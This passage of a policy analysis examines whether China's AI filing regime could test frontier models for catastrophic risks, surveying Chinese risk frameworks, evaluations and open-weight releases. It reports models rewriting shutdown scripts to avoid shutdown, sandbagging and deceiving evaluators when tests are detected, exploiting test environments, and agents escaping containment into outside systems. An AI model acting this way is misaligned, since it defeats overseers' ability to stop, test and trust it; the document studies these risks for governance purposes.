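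Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro included such tests. The model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases to avoid being shut down, compared with 12 per cent with guardrails. In terms of the three factors, the model seems to have a worrying tendency but too little capability to do much with it. A test of capability alone would have missed this tendency, which a more capable successor might inherit.

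However, that 40 per cent is hard to interpret. Concordia AI noticed that in some of the standard tests, including the shutdown test, the model often recognised that it was being tested, and it warns readers to treat those results with care.

If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a good result may not hold after the test. A bad result can also mislead, if the model treats an artificial scenario as a puzzle and does something it would never do in a real job. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 40 per cent. A model might also deliberately underperform on a capability test, a danger that Chinese officials have begun to warn about. These problems matter little for most of the filing's present questions, because a company mainly needs the model to give acceptable answers, and an answer is just as acceptable if the model recognises that an official is reading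 it.

Testers can reduce the problem but not solve it. They can make the simulated job more realistic, vary it so that models do not learn to recognise it, and search the logs for signs that the model suspected a test. Concordia AI also checked its logs for shortcuts, and found that the model sometimes searched directly for the answer or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of doing the task.

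These tests also need secure facilities, because an agent with real tools can do damage. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, August 2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had broken out of a British government environment for cyber tests. Content tests, which only put questions to a chatbot, carry no comparable danger, so officials who are used to them may have little experience of containing a model.

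### Chinese tests that already exist

Much of this work is already under way in China, outside the filing. In July 2025 the nonprofit research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider social risks. It defines loss of control to include a gradual decline in human oversight as well as AI systems that undermine it.

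The framework relies mainly on two kinds of boundaries, red lines and yellow lines. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept. Zhang and colleagues report that one of the biological red lines is a model lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. Yellow lines are concrete scenarios that could lead to a red-line outcome, and they serve as early warnings. To draw them, developers consider where people will use the model, who or what could cause harm with it, and which capabilities would make the harm possible.

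The two lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone as usual, with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over deployment, such as identity checks on users and filters on inputs and outputs. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk. The filing has no equivalent of the yellow zone, since a service is either accepted or sent back for changes.

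The laboratory then applied the scheme in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which tested 18 models. Eight were Chinese, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and the others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For cyberattacks, the researchers set hacking challenges and had agents try to turn a vulnerability into a working attack. For biology, they tested what hazardous knowledge the models had, whether the models refused to share it, and whether they could find errors in laboratory protocols. For loss of control, they tested whether models were dishonest under pressure or deliberately underperformed, and whether an agent could install a working copy of itself on another machine. Companies do not have to check for self-copying when they file, but this Chinese laboratory has publicly tested for it.

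No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most stayed in the green zone for self-copying and deception, although some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, reached yellow. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion.

For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed study before drawing a firmer conclusion. This is a sensible reading of benchmark results, given the gap Hong and colleagues later found between exam performance and practical lab work. The finding is a reason for more testing, but a regulator could not use it alone to decide whether to accept a filing.

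The latest version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, including systems from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu and Tencent. It expands the cyber tests to 32 environments and adds a scenario in which an agent has the chance to copy itself while facing repeated threats of termination.

Two of their findings bear on how a filing test would work. Models became dishonest in unrelated areas as well when only 1 to 5 per cent of the data used for further training was flawed. A small update could therefore change a model's behaviour in ways that its developer did not intend or notice. Liu and colleagues also studied agents that pick up bad habits as they build up their own memories and tools, and found that explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection. An extra instruction to the model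 may be enough to fix a bad answer in a content test, but it would be a poor basis for approving an unsafe agent.

The new version left biology out, so the laboratory's biological results still date from July 2025 and cover models far behind the frontier. Concordia AI has filled part of the gap with a monitoring platform that tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks across leading developers. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest biological score rose 38 per cent in a year and the highest loss-of-control score rose 50 per cent. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks and might lower the knowledge barrier for tasks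 such as laboratory troubleshooting.

The two organisations released version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026, and other Chinese groups are building their own tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and its partners. The CAC would not have to import its methods from abroad or invent them.

### What officials could reuse

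These researchers mostly lack authority. Shanghai AI Laboratory generally tests models that are already on the market, and in late November Concordia AI published results for a version of DeepSeek that, judging by its name, dates from 13 August. The CAC sees a model before the public does, and this early access is probably the most valuable thing the filing could contribute.

The present test accounts would be enough for a first round of benchmarks and jailbreaks. Concordia AI needed only API access to the model, with and without guardrails, and did not examine its internals. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because a tester who fails to elicit something dangerous may not have tried the right approach. For models with open weights, which anyone can retrain,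 they want evaluators to have full access and to try to remove the safeguards. For a closed service, officials could reasonably ask for less, but they would still need a version without guardrails, access to the tools that agents will use, and more time.

The documents would be easier to extend. Companies already submit a security self-assessment, so the CAC could ask them to add the results of their own dangerous-capability tests, the test conditions, and a description of their safeguards. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also disclose whether a model reasons at length before it answers, and whether they monitor the full reasoning or just the final output. Officials would have to check some of this independently, because companies can submit vague documents. Even the leading developers' frontier safety policies lack detail. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*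 (2025) scored every developer below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

At present, a company adjusts its model and resubmits it until officials are satisfied. This practice would be hard to carry over to tests for catastrophic risk. If a dangerous model had a 10 per cent chance of passing each round, and the rounds were independent, it would have a 65 per cent chance of passing within ten rounds. The company would also learn what the testers look for. A catastrophic-risk test would need new questions each time and a limit on how often a company could try again without showing what it had changed.

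Testing would also have to continue after launch. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a developer materially changes a model's training data, later stages of training, architecture, tools, agent abilities or release method. The filing standard leaves it to the company to reassess an updated model and does not require a new filing. This is a significant gap, given how little flawed data it took to make models dishonest in the laboratory's experiments.

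The formal power to delay a launch would not need to change, but delays would become longer and harder to predict, since removing a capability may mean retraining the model. To limit these delays, officials could reserve the demanding tests for a few models. Tse and colleagues propose a similar approach for open-weight models, in which releases more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation and those well below the frontier would get much lighter measures. Very few of the 1,245 services filed with the CAC would need more than a quick screening.

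The rest would be new: secret biological questions written by specialists, realistic environments for testing agents, secure places to run them, and people who can interpret the results. Several Chinese institutions could supply parts of this, and most of it could be put in place with enough money and time.

Setting a threshold is harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. The red line about lowering barriers to biological agents has the same problem. The CAC could choose a number, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model that makes novices at least 1.5 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. But the range that Hong and colleagues estimated, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1.5, so officials could not have determined from even the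 largest public trial whether the models of mid-2025 had crossed that threshold.

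## What Chinese safety frameworks and leaders say about catastrophic risk

Officials will only set a threshold if somebody with power over the filing wants one and accepts that it will sometimes delay a Chinese product. The best evidence of what these officials think is the AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance that TC260 has published every September since 2024, and any worries they have about catastrophes are probably recorded there. TC260, which also writes the filing's test standard, drafts the framework under the CAC's guidance. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC's data and technology centre helped to write version 3.0.

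The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use it as a yardstick to judge companies, as 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reported. A company that ignores it may still have to explain why to the officials who handle its filing. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) introduced version 3.0 to foreign readers as a document issued by the Chinese government, which overstates its legal standing but probably describes its political backing fairly.

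### Three versions in three years

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Explains how models acquire such knowledge | Proposes research into shared rules on catastrophic risks; treats AI-driven cyberattacks as a separate category |
| Loss of control | A future danger, listed under ethics | A governance principle, with emergency stops | Reports of actual incidents as well as future dangers |
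| Risk grading | Proposed, without criteria | Three factors and five levels | The same three factors, with an appendix on grading |
| Testing | A testing system based on risk levels | An "AI safety assessment system" | Officials describe company tests, outside checks and spot checks |
| Registration | Recommended above a capability threshold | Absent from the main published summaries | No heading of its own |

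The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (v1.0, 2024) warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill people need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommended that developers keep sensitive data on these subjects out of their training material and get better at tracing what customers do with their systems.

A year later the committee described the danger in more detail, in passages quoted by Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. It said that training data is so broad that it may include the basics of weapons science, and that some systems also look things up in outside documents while they answer. Extremists could use both to acquire know-how, it warned. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern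 training inevitably takes in knowledge with dangerous uses.

Yet one of the main remedies in version 2.0 was still to exclude the sensitive data from training. If models inevitably absorb some of this knowledge, filtering is not enough, and somebody has to check the finished model for it. Neither Jiang nor Sheehan and Singer mention such a check among the countermeasures.

The framework now places loss of control much higher than it did in version 1.0, which listed it last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and changes to the social order. In that version, TC260 described AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The matching countermeasures had little to do with loss of control. Developers were to filter out discrimination, and AI in government and critical infrastructure was to have good emergency controls.

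In version 2.0, TC260 added the risk that AI might make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Sheehan and Singer point to practical additions that call for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers to build in circuit breakers or a one-click stop for extreme situations.

Chinese experts took the new principle seriously. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained it as a guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. The CAC's decision to publish the commentary is more telling than Wang's enthusiasm, which is unsurprising because Wang's laboratory works on these risks.

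However, the Chinese term for loss of control, 失控, is about as broad as *anquan*. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. In ordinary use, the term covers both a machine that stops working according to its rules and people losing the ability to manage it. When TC260 lists agents "losing control" among the most prominent risks in version 3.0, it could therefore mean an agent that deletes the wrong files or one that resists its operators. The details in version 3.0 suggest that the drafters meant both.

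### Models that resist shutdown and mislead testers

Version 3.0 describes loss of control much more concretely than version 1.0. TC260 has added a risk called "behaviour that deviates from expectations", in which a model pursuing a task breaks rules, obtains system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceives its evaluators, hides its real abilities or refuses instructions.

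A box beside this entry describes three kinds of behaviour reported by the industry. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better assessment. Some also exploited weaknesses in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores.

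TC260 does not name the models that escaped, but the escapes probably include some from the summer of 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions that escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and that Kimi K3 escaped from its British test environment in August. Kimi K3 is Chinese, so a Chinese regulator can't treat escapes as a purely American problem.

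TC260, the committee behind the filing's question banks, concludes that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations harder to trust. In a second box, on cyberattacks, it reports that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step attacks by themselves in research and tests, and have broken through the limits of their test environments.

The preface also says that AI is starting to accelerate its own development, as models learn to optimise and improve themselves, and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads. The corresponding principle in version 1.0 called for timely protection of national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. Version 3.0 adds human survival and development to that list.

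The plainest reference to catastrophe is in the opening principles, where TC260 calls for active research into consensus rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The corresponding passage of version 1.0 has no such call. But TC260 commits only to research, and the consensus probably has to include foreign governments, since TC260 elsewhere wants international agreement on preventing loss of control. Reaching that consensus could take many years. The sentence that calls for the research also describes the innovative development of AI as the first priority.

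The research call also doesn't specify who would test a model, or when. Officials involved in version 3.0 gave a little more detail on television. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators recheck and make spot checks. Testing would continue throughout the process and change with the technology.

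The filing already includes company self-assessment and official checks, so the main addition would be independent verification. This would help with any dangerous-capability evaluation, because officials could rely on specialists outside the CAC. But Li did not mention biology, self-copying or a test that a frontier model must pass before launch.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the same programme that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails in models. Only the guardrail tests would bear directly on catastrophic misuse, since the other two mostly concern tampering with a model.

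The Chinese text of version 3.0 also gives more appendix space to managing the risks of agents (about nine pages) than to grading risks (about three). Cyberattacks and badly behaved agents seem to have replaced weapons as the most pressing severe risks, at least in the way officials presented the new version, and CNR's report on the release does not mention weapons.

### The recommendation to register powerful systems

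In one clause of version 1.0, TC260 came close to proposing what the filing lacks. It recommended registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems used in specific industries. Developers would have to show that they could protect these systems from design through maintenance.

MLex's *China introduces key management regimes in governance framework for AI safety* (2024) translated this as a "record-filing requirement". Unlike the existing filing, the clause would apply to a sufficiently capable system even if the public never used it, so it could cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

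The committee gave no number for the threshold and did not define computing or reasoning capacity. These terms could refer to the computing power used in training, the computing power available when the system runs, or scores on some set of problems. In the same section, the committee called for a testing system based on risk levels but did not make registration depend on passing a test.

It is unclear whether TC260 has kept the registration clause. Sheehan and Singer, SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* all describe the second version without mentioning it, although Geopolitechs goes through the governance measures, including ethical reviews, evaluation systems and shared risk databases. None of the headings in version 3.0 refers to registration, but the section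 on safety management measures is broad enough to include it. The clause may have survived in some form, but officials and commentators no longer draw attention to it.

Risk grading has received much more attention and could serve part of the same purpose. Version 1.0 of the framework had only the general idea of grading AI systems. According to SESEC, version 2.0 grades risks on five levels (low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious) based on where people use the AI, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. In version 3.0, TC260 keeps the three factors and says that safety measures should match the grade.

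If the top two levels required a dangerous-capability evaluation before launch, the CAC would have a simple way to pick out the few models that need one. But the scheme was designed for AI applications, and a general chatbot is hard to grade. A leading chatbot would rank high on intelligence and scale but lower on sensitivity of use, since answering questions is much less sensitive than running a power grid. Its level would depend on how regulators combined the three factors. A model that only a few researchers can use would be even harder to grade, because its small scale would count toward a lower level however capable it was.

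### Signals from higher up

TC260 can recommend tests, but a rule that delays the products of China's leading companies would probably need support from much higher up. Senior leaders have spoken about AI emergencies and human control several times since early 2025. Their statements vary widely in legal force, and most have little to do with testing before launch.

| Signal | Force | Closest thing to a pre-launch test |
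|---|---|---|
| Industry safety commitments, December 2024 | Voluntary pledge | Companies promise safety assessments before public release |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Government plan | "Mass monitoring and prevention" |
| Xi Jinping to the Politburo, April 2025 | Political direction | Technical monitoring and early warning |
| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI, September 2025 | Non-binding guidance | Preparation for incidents and monitoring of live services |
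| Amended Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Binding law | Risk monitoring and assessment, in general terms |
| Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | Political direction | None reported |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Non-binding guidance | Company tests, outside checks and official spot checks |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Party commentary | None reported |

The emergency plan lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Zhang and colleagues define catastrophic events as those that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and they take the listing as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering such risks from AI.

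Zhang and colleagues may be reading too much into the list, because it also includes network data security, and most data security failures cause no deaths. The plan includes AI in the state's emergency system, which affects who responds to an AI incident, but it is weaker evidence about which incidents officials think are possible.

At the Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. The State Council later promised agile governance and tiered management for emerging technologies, including AI, in a white paper on national security. Early warning could include a pre-launch test, and Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that dangerous-capability evaluations fit into the prevention and monitoring phases of China's emergency system. But an official could also satisfy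 Xi's instruction by monitoring services after launch.

TC260 drafted emergency guidelines for generative AI in December 2024 and issued them the following September. They sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They also recommend automated monitoring of what users ask and what the model answers. A company that followed the guidelines would be better prepared for misuse, but could still launch a model without knowing whether it makes a biological weapon easier to develop.

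The amended Cybersecurity Law is the only binding measure in the table. Lawmakers added language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, which could give the CAC another legal basis for demanding tests, but the CAC would need to write the detailed requirements itself. Article 17 is already broad enough for that, so lack of legal authority is probably not the main obstacle.

The clearest commitment to testing before launch comes from companies. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a pledge organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance to assess safety before making models and services public. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to strengthen assessments of AI misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the signatories did not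 say which fields they meant.

Xi's remarks at the World AI Conference in July 2026 were closer to the framework's language. He asked the authorities to watch AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, two of the three risk categories TC260 had used since version 2.0, and said that AI should "always remain under human control". TC260 used almost the same phrase in version 3.0 two months later. The standards committee and the top leadership evidently now use more similar language, though it is hard to tell who borrowed from whom. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reports.

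In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), quotes Sheehan's view that no outlet this authoritative had used stronger language on existential risk.

The same post gives reasons for caution. Some Chinese readers understand the essay's term, 智能爆发, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. Others may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The essay also does not call for slowing AI down. It appeared a few days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may have been thinking partly of foreign readers. After the meeting, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", but the Chinese record gives little detail.

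### Does guidance turn into binding rules?

Sheehan and Singer make the best case that the framework foreshadows binding rules. They compare it with the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by autumn 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on risk grading.

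They also think the framework is mainly for readers in China, although TC260 publishes an English translation and refers to China's international AI initiative, which might suggest a diplomatic purpose. TC260 released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and it released version 3.0 at the same event a year later. The framework also contains detailed instructions for developers, written by a team of Chinese companies and institutes, which would hardly be necessary if it were meant mainly to impress foreigners.

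The labelling example is weaker than it looks. MLex notes that TC260 had already issued a guide to labelling AI content in 2023, a year before the first framework, so the framework may have helped that work but did not start it. The CAC's quick action on labels is also a poor guide to how it will handle AI-related pathogen risks, because labels help with its traditional job of controlling what circulates online.

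The filing standard provides better evidence. TC260 published its warnings about weapons and loss of control in September 2024, seven months before the final standard, but the standard has no test for either. The drafting may have been too far along by then, but the omission is some evidence that warnings in the framework don't soon become filing requirements.

Agents are a more encouraging case. The CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on them in May 2026, and by late July the standards administration had commissioned a mandatory standard on their safety. Regulators were already developing rules for agents when TC260 expanded its treatment of them in version 3.0 of the framework. This supports Sheehan and Singer's broader view that the framework is a good guide to what Chinese regulators are working on, even if it does not always precede their rules.

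### Growth, content control and the cost of delay

Others doubt that the warnings affect practice much. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that American laboratories fear loss of control and ask the government for gates, while China's leaders note the risks and the country "pragmatically ships". Parekh also points out that Chinese AI leaders have not written long public essays on AI's dangers like those of their American counterparts.

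The essays are weak evidence, since a regulator can impose a test whether or not companies have asked for it. American companies have also released many models while publishing their warnings. Still, Chinese developers' attitudes could affect how hard they resist a test. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Developers who see self-improvement as ordinary engineering are unlikely to welcome a long official test for loss of control.

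Geopolitechs made a more measured version of the sceptical argument when version 2.0 appeared. It said that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding law after its rules on generative AI, and that many academic debates on AI governance seemed to have little influence on policy. On this account, the annual framework lets the CAC keep its influence without legislating. That description fitted September 2025 fairly well, but it fits less well after the amended Cybersecurity Law and the binding rules on human-like companions. Still, none of those measures requires a test for catastrophic risk, so the sceptics' main point can stand even though regulation has sped up again.

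Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect this to change. They also judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". In August 2025 the State Council launched its "AI+" drive to spread AI quickly through the economy and society. Five months later the government's own China Academy of Information and Communications Technology warned in a report on AI safety governance that safety testing was getting harder and that traditional management mechanisms were not adapting easily.

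Wen Yuheng argues that safety and growth are not simply at odds. In a longer version of the television interview, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen calls for a moving balance, with stricter measures for riskier innovations and lighter ones for less risky innovations. Wen adds that an unsafe innovation may do so much damage that it is not really effective innovation. This would fit the idea of reserving demanding tests for a few frontier models. But Wen is a scholar, and no official has yet said publicly that a leading Chinese model should wait for months while testers study it.

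Rivalry with the United States could make Chinese leaders more or less willing to use filing to oversee catastrophic risk. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. That concern gives him good reason to fund research on dangerous capabilities. But a Chinese filing requirement could not hold back the American models he named, and he might think that delaying Chinese models would put China further behind. However, a Chinese model that could attack foreign networks could also attack Chinese ones, so the same concern might eventually justify testing Chinese models.

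The third premise is therefore only partly true. The CAC and TC260 clearly know about the dangers, and senior leaders have told officials to keep AI under human control. There is much less evidence that anyone with power over the filing wants to use it to oversee catastrophic risk, or would accept the delays.

Of the two main dangers, the prospects for oversight also seem better for loss of control than for help with biological weapons. Loss of control overlaps with problems regulators already have to deal with, such as agents that exceed their permissions or break into other systems, and tests for these could be extended to more serious cases. Help with biological weapons doesn't overlap with everyday problems in this way. TC260 has warned about it since 2024, but has repeatedly recommended filtering the training data, which a company can report having done without anyone testing the model.

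## Models and uses that the filing does not reach

A Chinese company has to file before it opens a service to the mainland public. This makes sense for political content, since a chatbot cannot influence public opinion before the public can use it. But a model that can help someone develop a pathogen or break into other computers is dangerous as soon as one person can run it. That may happen months before launch, in a foreign country, or on a stranger's hardware after the developer has released the model for download.

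### Models that stay inside the company

Under Article 2 of the 2023 measures, a company that develops a model without offering it to the mainland public does not have to file it. The company can train a frontier model, let its own engineers use it and connect it to its own computers, all without telling the CAC.

Serious accidents have already happened at this stage. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy on Chinese policy, says OpenAI had deliberately lowered the system's guardrails to see what it could do. Developers have good reasons to run such tests, but if a Chinese developer lost control of an agent during one, a check before public launch would come too late.

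Officials probably know more about unreleased models than Article 2 requires. In July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met leading AI companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the talks included unreleased models, but the ministry was worried about foreigners obtaining or stealing the technology. A company might mention at such a meeting that its next model is unusually good at hacking, but no known rule requires it to.

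The closest thing to a rule for internal models was TC260's nonbinding 2024 recommendation to register systems above a capability threshold.

### Business customers and users abroad

Article 2 also exempts products that a company sells only to other businesses. Bit Wise heard in 2024 that some companies had filed such products anyway, though it is hard to say how common this is. The exemption could matter a good deal for biological risk, because a company's customers may include laboratories whose staff already have the practical skills that the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial lacked.

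There is no comparable sign of stricter practice for services abroad. A company could offer a model to customers in Singapore or Brazil without ever filing it, as long as it kept the service closed to the mainland public. Most leading Chinese developers also want customers at home, so they would usually file some version of the model eventually. But the foreign version might be released first or have weaker safeguards.

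### New versions and new tools

After the CAC accepts a service, the filing standard leaves it to the company to reassess later versions. Very few filings have been changed, which suggests that practice is not much stricter than the standard.

A model can change quickly after launch. Alibaba put Qwen3.8-Max-Preview on its cloud service in July 2026. According to 中华网's *阿里放出2.4万亿参数模型* (2026), the company's documents warned that the preview would keep changing and that a final version might replace it. Users could already connect it to web search and a code interpreter, which lets a model run the programs it writes. An official who tested the model only by asking it questions in a chat window would have learned little about what it could do with these tools, and the version tested might no longer have been available to users a month later.

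Users can also add tools themselves. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's own computer and works with whichever language model they connect to it. It can read files, send messages and carry out tasks, so a model that the CAC accepted as a chatbot can control a computer.

Chinese officials responded to OpenClaw after people had started using it. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned that badly configured copies exposed users to cyberattacks and data leaks, and advised organisations to check their settings and access controls. In March, according to press reports, authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including banks, against installing it on office computers. This was a fairly quick response to a fairly ordinary security problem. The warnings could protect the state's own offices but could not remove OpenClaw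 from private computers, and there was no filing for the authorities to withdraw.

### Kimi K3

Open-weight models are the widest gap. Article 17 applies to companies that provide a service, and a model that people download and run themselves is not obviously a service. Someone in China who builds a public chatbot on the model has to file or register the chatbot, but someone who runs the model privately does not.

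The most important case so far is Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot. 人民网's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), which made it the largest open model in the world at the time. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. K3 ranked first on a front-end coding leaderboard based on blind tests by developers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

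Very little is known about what officials checked before the weights came out. Kimi was already an established chatbot, so Moonshot may have relied on an earlier filing. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion among the newsletter's staff shortly before the weights appeared, contains two different guesses. Aqib Zakaria saw no government system for noticing that a model could do real damage, and did not think the regulators checked for cyber or biological capabilities. Irene Zhang accepted that the written rules include no biological test, but thought the CAC was probably in close contact with the companies and doubted that officials knew nothing about a model's capabilities before its release.

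These guesses are compatible, because officials may well hear from a company that its new model is strong and still have no test for whether it is dangerous. The timing of the release suggests that nobody held the weights back for long. Moonshot announced a date and then released the weights before it, which would have been hard if the company had been waiting for an official decision that could go either way. It might, however, have obtained approval before the announcement.

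The eleven days between the launch and the release of the weights would have been long enough for benchmarks and a round of jailbreak tests, but much too short for a laboratory trial. Lily Ottinger, also of ChinaTalk, wonders whether the wait meant that Chinese AI laboratories were starting to think more about dangerous releases. The reason may also have been commercial, because until the weights are released, anyone who wants the model has to use the company's service. Alibaba likewise offered Qwen3.8 through its cloud first and promised the weights "soon", without giving a date.

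### Why nobody can recall the weights

If a closed service proves dangerous, the company can switch it off, and Article 21 lets the authorities make it do so. Neither the company nor the state can do this with open weights. Cheung and Wang explain that after people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face.

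Moonshot could publish a safer version of K3, but users could keep running the original. By the time K3 broke out of its British test environment in August, anyone with enough hardware could already have a copy. If the testers had instead found a serious biological danger, the Chinese authorities could have suspended Moonshot's own service but could have done almost nothing about the copies.

The filing's checks also lose much of their value when the weights are public. To pass them, a company can rely partly on keyword lists and classifiers that run alongside the model in its own service, and these are not released with the weights. A user can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests.

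Some people in the industry think the danger is small. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to deploy the best Chinese models at a scale that would threaten China's security. The United States has the computing power, but it has stronger models of its own.

K3's size is an obstacle to running it, though probably not a very high one. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which a dozen chips with 120 gigabytes each could just hold. In ChinaTalk's discussion, Zakaria cites a roughly matching estimate of about a dozen chips and a couple of million dollars. Most individuals could not afford that, but a criminal group or a rich fanatic could, and renting the chips for a few weeks would cost far less than buying them.

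The engineer's argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants to attack thousands of computers at once may need many copies of a model, and so a lot of hardware, but getting help with a pathogen takes only one copy and some time.

### Proposals for tiered release

Several Chinese scholars have proposed treating open models differently according to how powerful or sensitive they are. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented one such scheme in May 2026 at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers would only have to file basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Technology that bears directly on national security would in principle stay closed.

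Huang Li, another scholar, proposes something closer to a test for catastrophic risk, a negative list of models that developers may not release openly. It would include any model whose parameters could help somebody work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. If officials took this literally, it would probably rule out the open release of most frontier models, since nearly all of them can find some software weaknesses. Officials would therefore need a threshold, and would face the difficulties that Hong and colleagues' trial illustrates.

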